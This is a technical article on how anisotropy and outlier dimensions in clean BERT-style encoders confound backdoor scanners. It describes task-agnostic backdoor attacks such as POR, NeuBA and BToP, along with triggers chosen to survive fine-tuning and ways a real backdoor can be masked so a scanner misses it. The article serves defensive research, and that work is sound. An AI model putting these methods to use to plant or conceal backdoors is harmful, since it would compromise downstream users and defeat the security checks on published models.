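# Anisotropy and outlier dimensions in transformer encoders as confounders for backdoor scanning

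## Pretrained encoders, backdoors and what a scanner measures

A text encoder is a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other software can classify, search or compare. The best-known example is BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, ALBERT and DeBERTa are close relatives. Most users download a pretrained encoder from a public repository such as Hugging Face and adapt it, rather than training one from scratch. Anyone can upload a model there, including one with a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden response to a particular word or phrase, the trigger, that doesn't affect how the model handles ordinary text. Backdoor scanners are programs that inspect models for this kind of tampering. Many look for embeddings that are suspiciously alike, or for neurons with extreme values, but clean BERT-style encoders often have both. They tend to give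 unrelated texts similar embeddings, which researchers call anisotropy, and a few of their dimensions, called outlier dimensions, have values far larger than the rest.

If a security team tests a downloaded BERT-style encoder on unrelated sentences and finds an average similarity of 0.69 between their embeddings, that is almost no evidence of a backdoor, because a clean encoder can score nearly as high. On this scale, 1 means that two embeddings point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports an average similarity for ordinary texts of 0.6876 in a BERT model backdoored for the study and 0.6383 in a clean one. The paper gives one number per condition and no spread, so two clean BERTs might well differ by as much.

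Text containing the trigger did separate the two models. The average similarity between triggered texts was 0.9908 in the backdoored BERT and 0.6517 in the clean one. But the security team doesn't know the trigger and has to search for one, and a search can find an apparent trigger in a clean model too.

### From text to embedding

An encoder first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's tokenizer, for example, splits "heterogenous" into four tokens. Each token starts as a vector (768 numbers in the base-size BERT, 1,024 in the large one), and a stack of 12 or 24 layers updates these vectors in turn, each layer mixing in information from the other tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state, and each position in that vector is a dimension. The backdoor literature often calls a dimension of the output a neuron.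 BERT also puts a special token, [CLS], which stands for no word, in front of every text. By convention, its final hidden state serves as the embedding of the whole text, and most classifiers built on BERT use only that.

LayerNorm, short for layer normalization, rescales the hidden states twice in every BERT layer. It takes the 768 numbers of one token, subtracts their mean μ, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies to each dimension i its own scale γ and bias β:

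LayerNorm(h)ᵢ = γᵢ · (hᵢ − μ) / σ + βᵢ

(Implementations add a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero.) The mean and standard deviation change from token to token. Training sets the scale and bias, which then stay fixed, so a dimension with an unusually large scale or bias tends to stand out whatever the input.

To compare two embeddings u and v, researchers nearly always use cosine similarity:

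cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u₇₆₈v₇₆₈) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity multiplies two embeddings dimension by dimension, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the embeddings' lengths. It ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (same direction). A few dimensions where both embeddings have similar, large values can account for most of the sum.

An encoder gets its weights in two stages. In pretraining, the developer hides words in a large unlabelled corpus and trains the network to fill them in. In fine-tuning, the user puts a small classifier, the head, on top of the [CLS] output and trains head and encoder together on labelled examples, such as spam and non-spam. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) points out that the finished head computes the label only from the encoder's output, so anyone who controls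 that output controls the label.

### What the attacker trains for

A task-agnostic backdoor exploits exactly this. The attacker works on the pretrained encoder before any downstream task is known, and so can't tie a trigger to a label such as "not spam". The attacker ties it to an output instead: a predefined vector that the encoder should give whenever the trigger is present. Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *LMSanitator*, put the main attacks of this type into one formula, which in slightly simplified notation asks for the weights θ that minimise

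λₑ · E[ Lₑ( f(x ⊕ t; θ), v ) ] + λᵤ · E[ Lᵤ( f(x; θ) ) ]

Here f is the encoder, x an ordinary text, x ⊕ t the same text with the trigger t inserted, v the predefined vector, and E an average over texts. The effectiveness loss Lₑ grows with the distance between the triggered output and v, and the utility loss Lᵤ grows as the encoder gets worse at handling clean text. The two λ's set the balance between the losses.

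The attacker needs the utility loss. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) warn in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* that without it, the output for ordinary text also drifts to the predefined vector, which would ruin the encoder and reveal the backdoor. When both losses are low, f(x ⊕ t) ≈ v for practically any x, so unrelated texts that share a trigger get nearly the same embedding. This convergence is called collapse. The embeddings of clean texts stay roughly where they were because the attacker trains the model to preserve them, which is why the security team's average over ordinary sentences carried so little information.

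Poisoning an encoder takes little computing. Wei and colleagues poisoned a RoBERTa-base model in under 25 minutes on a single RTX 3090 graphics card. Fine-tuning is a harder problem for the attacker because it changes the weights after the model is released. Attackers usually respond by choosing triggers that will rarely appear in the user's data. When Zhang and colleagues used triggers that occurred in the fine-tuning data, fewer than 20% of their attacks on a spam dataset succeeded, while rarer tokens worked much better.

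### POR, NeuBA and BToP

The POR ("predefined output representation") attack of Shen and colleagues keeps a frozen copy of the clean encoder next to the one in training. On clean text, the loss is the squared difference between the two models' outputs, summed over all tokens. On triggered text, training moves the [CLS] output towards the predefined vector while matching every other token's output to the frozen copy's. (For named entity recognition, where the head labels each word, they target all the tokens.) Because a POR backdoor aimed at classifiers is trained to change only the [CLS] output, a scanner that averaged over all tokens would presumably dilute the signal.

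The predefined vectors consist of blocks of +1 and −1. Using both signs helps because a head computes scores W·v + b, and an attacker who does not know W or b but wants a second trigger to produce the opposite label can hardly do better than −v. Shen and colleagues tried two layouts on the 768 dimensions of BERT. POR-1 divides the vector into eight blocks and switches them from −1 to +1 one at a time, which gives nine vectors. POR-2 divides it into three blocks and uses all eight combinations of signs. Neighbouring POR-1 vectors differ in one block and so have a cosine similarity of 0.75, whereas the closest POR-2 vectors have a similarity of one third. The wider spacing probably helps explain why POR-2 triggers reached more labels, on average 95% of the four classes in a news dataset, compared with 75% for POR-1.

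NeuBA, the "neuron-level backdoor attack" of Zhang and colleagues, also targets [CLS]. *UOR (2023)*, a later paper on attacks of this family, distinguishes NeuBA from POR by how they define their vectors. NeuBA's utility loss, unlike POR's, uses no frozen copy. It continues ordinary pretraining on clean text, which constrains the clean [CLS] output less, and Wei and colleagues suspect that some clean sentences set off NeuBA backdoors. The attack is still effective. On a BERT fine-tuned for sentiment, its triggers, rare symbols such as ≈ and ⊕, forced the positive label in 100% of cases and the negative label in 93%. Accuracy on clean text was 93.2%, against 93.6% for an untouched model.

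BToP targets users who work with prompts. They put a text in a template with a gap ("It was a ___ movie") and take the word the model predicts for the gap as the answer, so the attack targets the output of the mask token that fills the gap. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, fix this output to a predefined vector. The effectiveness loss is the distance to that vector, and the utility loss is ordinary word prediction. For RoBERTa-large, they took the six orderings of two +1s and two −1s and repeated each 256 times to fill 1,024 dimensions, so that any two vectors are perpendicular or opposite. The attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on average over six datasets. Its objective does not require [CLS] to collapse, so a scan that checks only that token could miss it.

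Some attacks do not send triggered texts to a single predefined vector. *Apple of Sodom* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2022) describes one that sends each triggered text to the negative of its own clean embedding. Since cos(−u, −v) = cos(u, v), two triggered texts are ideally exactly as similar as they were before the trigger was added, which leaves no collapse for a scanner to find.

### Statistic, threshold and errors

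Defenders usually have to scan the model itself for backdoors. They could in principle look for poisoned examples in the training data, but *Assimilation Matters (2025)*, a study of text encoders in vision-language models, notes that these data are usually private.

Such a scan computes a number for a model, called the scan statistic, and flags the model if that number passes a threshold. Neural Cleanse, an older scanner for image classifiers, uses an "anomaly index" with a threshold of 2. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) backdoored one image encoder and built three classifiers on it. Their anomaly indices were 2.18, 1.23 and 1.49, so Neural Cleanse flagged only the first. A second scanner, ABS, with a threshold of 0.88, scored them 1.00, 0.44 and 0.36 and also flagged only the first. The two classifiers that passed had no class matching the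 attacker's target.

If the aim is to judge the encoder, those two passes are false negatives, because the scanner lets a backdoored model through. A false positive is a clean model that the scanner flags. Error rates can vary a lot between architectures. In one set of tests by Wei and colleagues on the [CLS] output, LMSanitator produced 9 false positives in 60 scans of clean RoBERTa-base models and none in 60 scans of clean BERT-base models.

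A collapse test searches for an input change that makes the embeddings of different inputs converge. LMSanitator does this for text encoders, and DECREE, by Feng and colleagues, does it for image encoders. The test statistic might be the similarity the search achieves or the size of the change it needs.

A neuron test flags extreme or unusually influential neurons, dimensions or weights, and the idea has some experimental support. The repair method Fine-Pruning removes neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs and then retrains the model. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to their backdoored BERT, attack success on the sentiment task fell from 100% and 93% to 8.7% and 12.5%. They also noticed that the normalization parameters of a backdoored image network had grown much larger than those of clean networks, and guessed that the backdoor was stored there. However, every entry of a POR vector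 is +1 or −1, so a neuron test that looked only for one huge value in the triggered output would find nothing.

### Mimicry and masking

A confounder is a benign property of a model that shifts the scan statistic. Anisotropy may confound collapse tests, and outlier dimensions may confound neuron tests. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by recording both properties in many clean encoders and checking whether a scanner's mistakes correlate with them. The idea is an inference from separate research on the geometry of clean encoders and on scanners.

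The shift can cause two kinds of error. In mimicry, the benign property looks like a backdoor and produces a false positive. For example, if the downloaded spam-filter encoder turns out to be clean, the scanner has mistaken the usual similarity among such an encoder's embeddings for collapse.

In masking, the benign property hides a real backdoor and produces a false negative. For example, suppose a neuron test scores all 768 dimensions and flags any that lies more than four standard deviations from the mean (the numbers are invented). Nearly all the scores have a standard deviation of 1. A planted dimension with a score of 6 lies about 5.9 standard deviations from the mean, so the scanner flags it. If the model also has a benign outlier dimension with a score of 60, the defender may ignore it in the results, knowing that clean models have it too, but still include it when calculating the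 standard deviation. The standard deviation then rises to about 2.4, which puts the planted dimension only 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, and the model passes.

Moving the threshold doesn't fix both problems. Raising it until clean encoders are no longer flagged eliminates false positives from mimicry but makes every masked backdoor harder to detect.

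## Why clean embeddings resemble one another

Anisotropy is the expected cosine similarity of randomly paired embeddings from one layer of a model. If the embeddings point in all directions equally often, it is 0 and the layer is isotropic. In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh measured anisotropy in each layer of BERT, GPT-2 and an older model, ELMo, by averaging the cosine similarities between the hidden states of randomly chosen words. BERT's and GPT-2's vectors sat in a narrow cone, so even unrelated words had similar vectors.

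The method has hardly changed since. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) applies it to computer code, with N = 10,000 random pairs per layer:

A = (1/N) · Σᵢ cos( h(xᵢ), h(yᵢ) )

Here h(x) is the embedding of x at the layer in question. To judge whether A is high, it helps to know what chance would produce. In 768 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Their cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036 (compared with 0.25 in 16 dimensions), and only one pair in twenty has a cosine above 0.06. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, simulated this baseline and found that typical transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, average far above it.

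### What the average depends on

Suppose x and y are two embeddings drawn independently from the same layer, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The total variance, tr Σ, is the sum of the variances of all the dimensions. Because the draws are independent, the dot product x·y averages ‖μ‖². The squared length of an embedding averages ‖μ‖² + tr Σ. Dividing one by the other gives

E[cos(x, y)] ≈ ‖μ‖² / ( ‖μ‖² + tr Σ )

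The approximation assumes that all embeddings have about the same length, and it is exact when the lengths are equal. If lengths vary a lot, the long embeddings influence μ more than they influence the average cosine, and the approximation becomes less accurate. The assumption is fairly safe for single tokens in BERT, because LayerNorm gives every token the same length before it applies the scale and bias. Averages over many tokens vary more in length.

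Whatever the lengths of the embeddings, their expected cosine equals the squared length of the mean taken after each embedding is rescaled to length 1. A high average cosine therefore always means that the embeddings share a direction.

*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) measured 19 encoders on sentences from seven datasets. BERT-base had an average random-pair cosine of 0.549, so by the formula ‖μ‖² is about 1.2 times the total variance. RoBERTa-base had an average of 0.954, which implies a ratio of about 21. Nearly everything in a RoBERTa sentence embedding is therefore common to all sentences, and only a small remainder distinguishes them.

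### Four shapes that go by one name

Researchers also use "anisotropy" for properties that the average cosine doesn't measure. Parupudi, for instance, calls an encoder anisotropic when a single dimension holds more than 1% of the variance. Multilingual BERT therefore counts as well spread, even though its average cosine is 0.445.

William Rudman and colleagues proposed a different measure, IsoScore, in 2022. They argued, as *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) recounts, that isotropy properly means variance spread evenly over all directions, and that the average cosine fails to capture this. IsoScore uses only the eigenvalues λ of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the cloud's principal directions. The published procedure has several steps, but the algebra reduces to

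IsoScore = (k − 1) / (d − 1), where k = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

and d is the number of dimensions. The quantity k is the effective number of directions in use. It equals d when all the variances are equal and 1 when a single direction holds everything. The mean μ doesn't appear at all, so moving the whole cloud away from the origin leaves IsoScore unchanged while it can take the average cosine from 0 to nearly 1.

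Four invented clouds in 768 dimensions show how far the two measures can diverge:

| Cloud | Average cosine | IsoScore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shifted mean: equal variance in all directions, ‖μ‖² equal to the total variance | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Unequal variance: mean at the origin, half the variance in one direction, the rest spread evenly | 0 | 0.004 |
| Clusters: ten of equal size with perpendicular centres, each isotropic around its centre | 0.05 | 0.05 |
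| Low rank: mean at the origin, equal variance in 50 directions and none in the others | 0 | 0.06 |

Only the cloud with the shifted mean has a high average cosine, and it gets a perfect IsoScore. The low-rank cloud has an average cosine of 0, but the cosines of its individual pairs vary more than they would for random vectors in 768 dimensions. Their standard deviation is about 1/√50, or 0.14, so a cosine of 0.3 between two unrelated texts is not unusual in that cloud.

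In the cloud with clusters, the average cosine depends on which texts the researcher picks. Each centre in the example has a squared length equal to the variance around it, so two members of the same cluster have an expected cosine of 0.5, and members of different clusters have an expected cosine of 0. Someone who sampled only film reviews might therefore see a much higher average than someone who mixed reviews with contracts and recipes. Real embeddings may well behave like this. Parupudi cites a 2021 study by Xingyu Cai and colleagues, which found that the embedding space breaks up into clusters and curved sheets that are more isotropic locally than the space as a whole.

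These measures also disagree on real encoders. E5-large, a model made for text search, has a higher average cosine than BERT-base in Parupudi's data (0.696 against 0.549), so it is more anisotropic by the definition used here. But its IsoScore is also higher (0.118 against 0.064), so it is less anisotropic by Rudman's definition. The measures disagree because E5-large has a larger shared component but spreads the rest over roughly 120 effective directions, compared with about 50 for BERT-base.

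Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026) separate the two properties more cleanly in *MoganBert-TR*. They trained two Turkish encoders with the same architecture for 10,000 steps each. One learned to fill in hidden words throughout, as BERT does, while the other spent the first quarter of its steps learning to predict the next word. The strongest single direction accounted for 28.1% of the variance in the first encoder and 11.9% in the second, but the average cosine was nearly the same, at 0.973 and 0.960. Yet the second encoder was far better at search without further training, ranking the right passage among its top ten results 26.3% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the first.

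### Where the shared direction comes from

The older explanation starts from word frequencies. Jun Gao and colleagues argued in 2019 that rare and unused tokens push embeddings away from the origin in a common direction. The mechanism is easiest to see in the training step itself. To predict a word, the model compares a hidden state h with the vector e of every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the dot products into probabilities p. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for a token's vector is

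(p − 1) · h if the token is the right answer, and p · h if it isn't.

Each training step moves the correct token's vector towards the hidden state h and all other tokens' vectors away from it. Rare tokens are almost never correct, so their vectors all keep moving away from whatever the hidden states have in common. BERT uses the same vectors for input and prediction, so this drift also affects the input to the first layer. Daniel Biś and colleagues (2021) found that subtracting the mean left the embeddings almost perfectly isotropic, as one would expect if a shifted mean caused most of the anisotropy.

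Godey and colleagues doubted that rare tokens were the whole cause, and tested models that have almost none. They ran Wikipedia text through several models that read characters or bytes, including CANINE and ByT5, and averaged the cosine similarities at each layer. Every model was clearly anisotropic in at least one layer. The models that both read and predict characters or bytes seemed to be even more anisotropic, which is hard to explain by rare words.

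They also tested speech and image models. In three families of speech transformers (wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper), every layer of every model had an average cosine of at least 0.2. Most of the image transformers were also anisotropic in some layers. Convolutional image networks, which don't use attention in the same way, were mostly isotropic, with ResNet-50 as the exception. Some convolutional networks contain a normalization step that removes the mean, which could explain part of the difference, but ConvNeXt has no such step and was also isotropic.

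Godey and colleagues propose self-attention, the operation through which each token takes in information from the others, as a possible cause of this similarity. Each token has a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much weight the first token gives the second. Attention is sharp if most of the weight falls on a few tokens. To imitate a shared drift, Godey and colleagues added the same random vector to every input of an untrained BERT layer. The outputs were slightly more alike than the inputs at every strength of drift. Attention also became sharper as the drift grew, though only slightly when the drift was small.

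They also followed the training checkpoints of a MultiBERT, one of a set of BERT reproductions released for research. During training, the average query and the average key lined up in nearly every attention head, pointing in the same direction in early layers and in opposite directions in the last ones. Attention sharpened over the same period. They suggest that training favors sharp attention, that drifting queries and keys easily produce it, and that the hidden states become anisotropic as a result.

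This argument has a gap. Adding the same number to every input of a softmax doesn't change its output, so a large product between the average query and the average key doesn't sharpen attention by itself. A long average query can sharpen attention when multiplied by the differences between keys. That would still favour drifting queries, but it gives no obvious reason for the keys to drift as well. Godey and colleagues show that anisotropy and sharp attention occur together, but don't claim to have proved that sharp attention is impossible without anisotropy.

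Another of their tests is harder to interpret. For each model they checked whether layers with a longer mean vector also had a higher average cosine. This held for most token-based models but not for GPT-2, HuBERT or one Whisper model, and they concluded that anisotropy does not always come from drift. However, the average cosine depends on ‖μ‖² relative to the total variance. A layer whose embeddings are all longer can have a longer mean and the same cosine, so a missing correlation is weak evidence against drift. The results for image models are also uncertain, because two versions of the work disagree. The earlier version, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2023), reported that drift could explain the anisotropy of some convolutional networks but not of image transformers, while the 2024 paper reports the reverse.

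Calling anisotropy inherent to transformers seems too strong, because some transformers don't have it. Among Godey and colleagues' image models, MiT was isotropic and ViT had low average cosines in all its layers. Parupudi's list includes text transformers with an average cosine below 0.02, but these are weaker counterexamples than MiT. The figures cover only the final sentence embedding of models trained to keep unrelated texts apart, and the inner layers could still be anisotropic. Anisotropy is probably a tendency of self-attention under ordinary training that the training objective can override at the output.

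The newest account is more about how variance is spread across directions than about where the mean lies. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) argue that training preferentially amplifies a few directions along which language data already varies. They found that training gradients in both encoders and text generators were unusually large along these directions compared with control directions.

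Bernas and colleagues also tested the influence of word frequency by measuring how far each token's vector moved between training checkpoints. In the text generators Pythia and SmolLM2, frequent tokens tended to stay closer to their average position (a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance). In EuroBERT, the only encoder family in the test, the correlation was about −0.2 for the small model and 0.1 for the larger one. Bernas and colleagues suspect that EuroBERT's balanced multilingual data and the masking of half the words during training weaken the effect. Frequency may matter less for encoders than the early theory implied, although the test measured how token vectors moved, not their cosines.

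### Differences between encoders

Whatever the cause, the size of the effect varies enormously from one encoder to the next. These are some of Parupudi's figures for sentence embeddings:

| Encoder | How it forms the embedding | Average cosine | IsoScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-base | mean of tokens | 0.954 | 0.029 |
| ELECTRA-base | mean of tokens | 0.907 | 0.021 |
| E5-large | mean of tokens | 0.696 | 0.118 |
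| BERT-base | mean of tokens | 0.549 | 0.064 |
| Multilingual BERT | mean of tokens | 0.445 | 0.068 |
| BGE-base | [CLS] | 0.316 | 0.152 |
| BGE-large | [CLS] | 0.308 | 0.124 |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | mean of tokens | 0.018 | 0.370 |
| all-mpnet-base | mean of tokens | 0.016 | 0.222 |

RoBERTa-base and BERT-base have almost the same architecture, but the similarity between unrelated sentences is typically close to the maximum in RoBERTa-base and near the middle in BERT-base. A similarity of 0.9 between such sentences would therefore be surprisingly high in BERT-base but slightly low in RoBERTa-base.

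E5, BGE, MiniLM and the mpnet model have all had contrastive training, which rewards an encoder for giving related texts a higher similarity than unrelated ones. This training has nearly removed anisotropy in MiniLM, but E5's average similarity is still high, possibly because the standard contrastive loss depends only on the differences between similarities. An encoder that puts related texts at 0.9 and unrelated ones at 0.7 can do as well as one that puts them at 0.2 and 0. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar split on other data. Across 5,000 random text pairs, similarities were high for E5 and two other search models, ANCE and Arctic, and low for MiniLM and an mpnet model.

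A newer architecture doesn't necessarily solve the problem. ModernBERT is a redesign of BERT that handles longer texts and runs faster. Yılmaz and colleagues trained two Turkish encoders that follow its design, and both had an average cosine of about 0.96 or more, higher than any encoder in the table. Two briefly trained models in one language aren't enough evidence to blame the architecture, but a defender can't assume that a modern encoder is more isotropic than BERT.

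### Tokens, averages and [CLS]

Backdoor scanners usually compare the [CLS] outputs of whole texts. Most research on anisotropy uses other embeddings, and the resulting figures aren't interchangeable. Ethayarajh compared individual tokens, as did Godey and colleagues, and most of Parupudi's figures are for averages over all the tokens in a sentence.

Averaging token vectors into a sentence embedding raises the cosine between embeddings. Suppose random tokens have an average cosine of 0.3, so that ‖μ‖² makes up 30% of their squared length and variance the other 70%. Averaging 20 tokens doesn't change the mean, but if the tokens varied independently, it would cut the variance to a twentieth. The expected cosine between two sentences would then be 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.035), or about 0.90. Tokens in a real sentence share a topic and a context, so the variance shrinks less and the cosine rises less,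 but the token-level cosine can still badly understate the similarity between averaged sentence embeddings.

At the input to BERT's first layer, the [CLS] vector is identical for every text because its token and position never change. The cosine similarity between any two texts' [CLS] vectors is therefore exactly 1 at the input. The vectors begin to differ only as attention brings in information from the other tokens, so a scanner that reads [CLS] from an early layer should find very high similarities even in a clean model.

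How far the vectors have separated by the last layer presumably depends on the pretraining tasks. BERT's pretraining used [CLS] to judge whether two passages belonged together, so [CLS] had to reflect the text. RoBERTa's pretraining omitted that task, which put less pressure on its equivalent of [CLS] to vary between texts.

Published [CLS] figures seem to be scarce. The two in Parupudi's data, 0.316 for BGE-base and 0.308 for BGE-large, come from models trained to use [CLS] as a search embedding, and a raw encoder could easily score much higher. The clean BERT of Zhao and colleagues scores about 0.64, but it is only one model. A defender who wants a normal value for the [CLS] output of a raw RoBERTa or ModernBERT will probably have to measure it on a clean copy.

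## Outlier and rogue dimensions in clean models

The direction that embeddings share in a clean BERT encoder lies mostly along one of its 768 dimensions. In the eleventh layer, a single dimension accounts for 88% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. Researchers found such dimensions while studying which weights can be removed from a model, how to compare embeddings and how to compress models, and each line of work defined them differently.

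### Three definitions

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, look only at the weights. In each layer they take the scale γ and bias β of the final LayerNorm, and work out the mean and standard deviation of each over all dimensions. Dimension i stands out in that layer if

|γᵢ − mean(γ)| ≥ 3 · sd(γ) and |βᵢ − mean(β)| ≥ 3 · sd(β)

A dimension that stands out in at least half of the layers is an outlier dimension. BERT-base has two, 308 and 381 (counting from 0). In the published layer statistics, 308 meets both conditions in eight of the twelve layers and 381 in seven. Kovaleva and colleagues had to relax the rule for other models, requiring only a third of the layers for BERT-large and only two standard deviations for RoBERTa. The number of outliers in a model therefore depends partly on how strict the rule is.

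A dimension can be extreme because its LayerNorm scale is unusually small. In BERT-base, the scale of dimension 381 is below average in every layer and the smallest of all 768 in six of them. In layer 11, its scale is 0.185 and its bias is 1.234, compared with averages of 0.817 and −0.040, so LayerNorm shrinks the differences between tokens in that dimension and adds a large constant. Dimension 308 has the largest scale in the same layer, 1.671, which magnifies the differences between tokens in that dimension.

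In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) call a dimension rogue if it dominates the cosine similarity between the embeddings of random tokens. They set no fixed cut-off.

The remaining definition comes from work on quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and time. *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2021) counts a value as an outlier if it is more than six standard deviations from the mean of all activations at that point in the network. With 8 bits there are only 256 levels, so one huge activation forces the levels far apart and ordinary values lose precision. Quantizing all of BERT's activations cut its accuracy on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, from 84.9% to 42.7%. Accuracy returned to 82.6% when only the values after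 each feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, were left unquantized. Outliers in a few dimensions caused most of the problem.

| Definition | What it requires | Example | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme LayerNorm scale and bias | weights only | 308 and 381 in BERT-base | dimensions that are extreme only for certain tokens |
| Share of cosine similarity | embeddings of random tokens | 667 in XLNet | dimensions that vary a lot around zero |
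| Extreme activations | hidden states for sample texts | 180 in a fine-tuned BERT-base | dimensions that are extreme in other layers or for other texts |

Different definitions can select different outlier dimensions in the same model family. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, fine-tuned the uncased BERT-base on MNLI and counted extreme values in the feed-forward outputs of layers 10 and 11. Dimension 180 had the most in both layers, but the LayerNorm rule doesn't select it. More than 97% of the extreme values occurred at full stops, commas and the separator token that BERT puts at the end of a passage. Large values in dimensions 308 and 381 are less tied to particular tokens. Kovaleva and colleagues found abnormally large values at their outlier positions for up to 95% of tokens.

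A dimension can also be extreme in only one layer. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, examined the last layer of eight generative language models and selected each dimension whose median activation over 50,000 texts was among the top 1% of all values. They found 4 to 38 such dimensions per model, most of which weren't outliers in earlier layers. A rule that requires extreme values in half the layers would probably exclude most of them.

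### One dimension's share of the cosine

To measure dominance, Timkey and van Schijndel split the cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v into one term per dimension:

CCᵢ(u, v) = uᵢvᵢ / ( ‖u‖ · ‖v‖ )

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is a sum of one term per dimension. A dimension's share of a layer's anisotropy is its average term over many random pairs, divided by the anisotropy. Since the average cosine depends on the mean of the embeddings after they are rescaled to unit length, a dimension has a large share if its values average far from zero. In the last layer of XLNet, a relative of BERT that learns to predict words in varying orders, dimension 667 averages 180.0, while the other dimensions average −0.084.

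Timkey and van Schijndel ran Wikipedia articles through four models and drew 500,000 random token pairs. They then removed the dimensions with the largest shares, recomputed the cosines, and correlated the new values with the old. The squared correlation, r², is the proportion of the variation in the original cosines that the remaining dimensions can explain. These are their results for the two most anisotropic layers of each model:

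| Model and layer | Average cosine | Largest share | Second share | r², one removed | r², three removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, 10 | 0.396 | 81.7% | 0.4% | 0.119 | 0.123 |
| BERT, 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.3% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, 7 | 0.705 | 72.6% | 19.3% | 0.614 | 0.241 |
| RoBERTa, 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 26.2% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| GPT-2, 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 26.9% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
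| GPT-2, 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| XLNet, 10 | 0.887 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| XLNet, 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.124 | 0.150 |

(The published figures for removing three and five dimensions are identical in every transformer layer. That looks like a mistake, so the last column may not describe exactly three.)

In layer 11 of BERT, removing one of the 768 dimensions leaves an r² of only 0.046 between the original cosine similarities and the new ones. A list of the most similar token pairs would be almost entirely different without that dimension. Its value must be large and also vary between tokens, because a large constant value would raise all the cosines without changing their order much. The dimension therefore controls both the average similarity and which tokens look alike.

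After removing five dimensions, Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine of at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. They conclude that anisotropy is an artefact of a few dimensions and not a property of the whole space. That seems right for most of the anisotropy, but 0.25 is still far above what random directions would give, so a smaller shared component probably remains. The figures describe single tokens, and the shares could differ for [CLS] outputs or averaged sentence embeddings. Standardization, which rescales each dimension to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, removes a rogue dimension's disproportionate influence on cosine similarity.

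### What BERT loses without its outliers

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled outlier dimensions by setting their scale and bias to zero in every layer. Disabling dimensions 308 and 381 together changes 48 of BERT-base's approximately 110 million parameters. This raised the model's loss at filling in hidden words from 2.30 to 4.53, while disabling two random dimensions gave a loss of 2.31. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right word, so the geometric mean of that probability fell from about 10% to about 1% when the outliers were disabled. RoBERTa had a larger increase in loss, from 1.99 to 7.85.

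Parameter size explains only part of this. When Kovaleva and colleagues instead disabled the 24 largest scales in BERT-base, regardless of position, along with the matching biases, the loss rose only to 2.74. Disabling the 24 largest biases and the matching scales raised it to 3.42. The damage seems to depend on disabling the same position across layers.

Disabling both outliers also lowered the performance of fine-tuned models. BERT's score fell by 44.1 points, from 88.8, on STS-B, a test of judging how similar two sentences are in meaning. Its MNLI accuracy fell by 27.9 points. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with five fine-tuning runs per task and found a larger average drop on STS-B, from 89.0 to 35.7, although results varied a lot between runs.

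But BERT can learn to work without these dimensions. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both before fine-tuning, the STS-B score fell by only 1.6 points and no task lost more than 2.9. The tasks evidently don't need information that only the outliers hold. More likely, the rest of the network has adapted to the outliers and breaks when they are removed without further training. A defence that prunes extreme neurons could therefore wreck a clean classifier unless it retrains the model afterwards.

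### Why cosine share and influence come apart

Timkey and van Schijndel also tested whether rogue dimensions matter to a model's predictions. They set one dimension of one layer to zero and measured how far the predicted word probabilities moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

I(i, ℓ) = average over inputs of KL[ P ‖ P with hᵢ = 0 in layer ℓ ]

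In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity had almost no influence on the predictions. The mismatch was milder in BERT. The test covered the last four layers of each model, with 10,000 predictions each.

This seems to contradict Kovaleva and colleagues, who raised XLNet's loss from 5.2 to 8.4 by disabling two dimensions. But they disabled those dimensions in all layers, while Timkey and van Schijndel changed one layer at a time. An early change affects every later layer, so the damage can build up. In BERT, Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling the outliers in the last layer alone didn't disrupt the model, and that the loss grew as they included more layers. They also chose their XLNet dimensions by the effect on the loss, while Timkey and van Schijndel used cosine share, so the two studies may not have removed the same ones.

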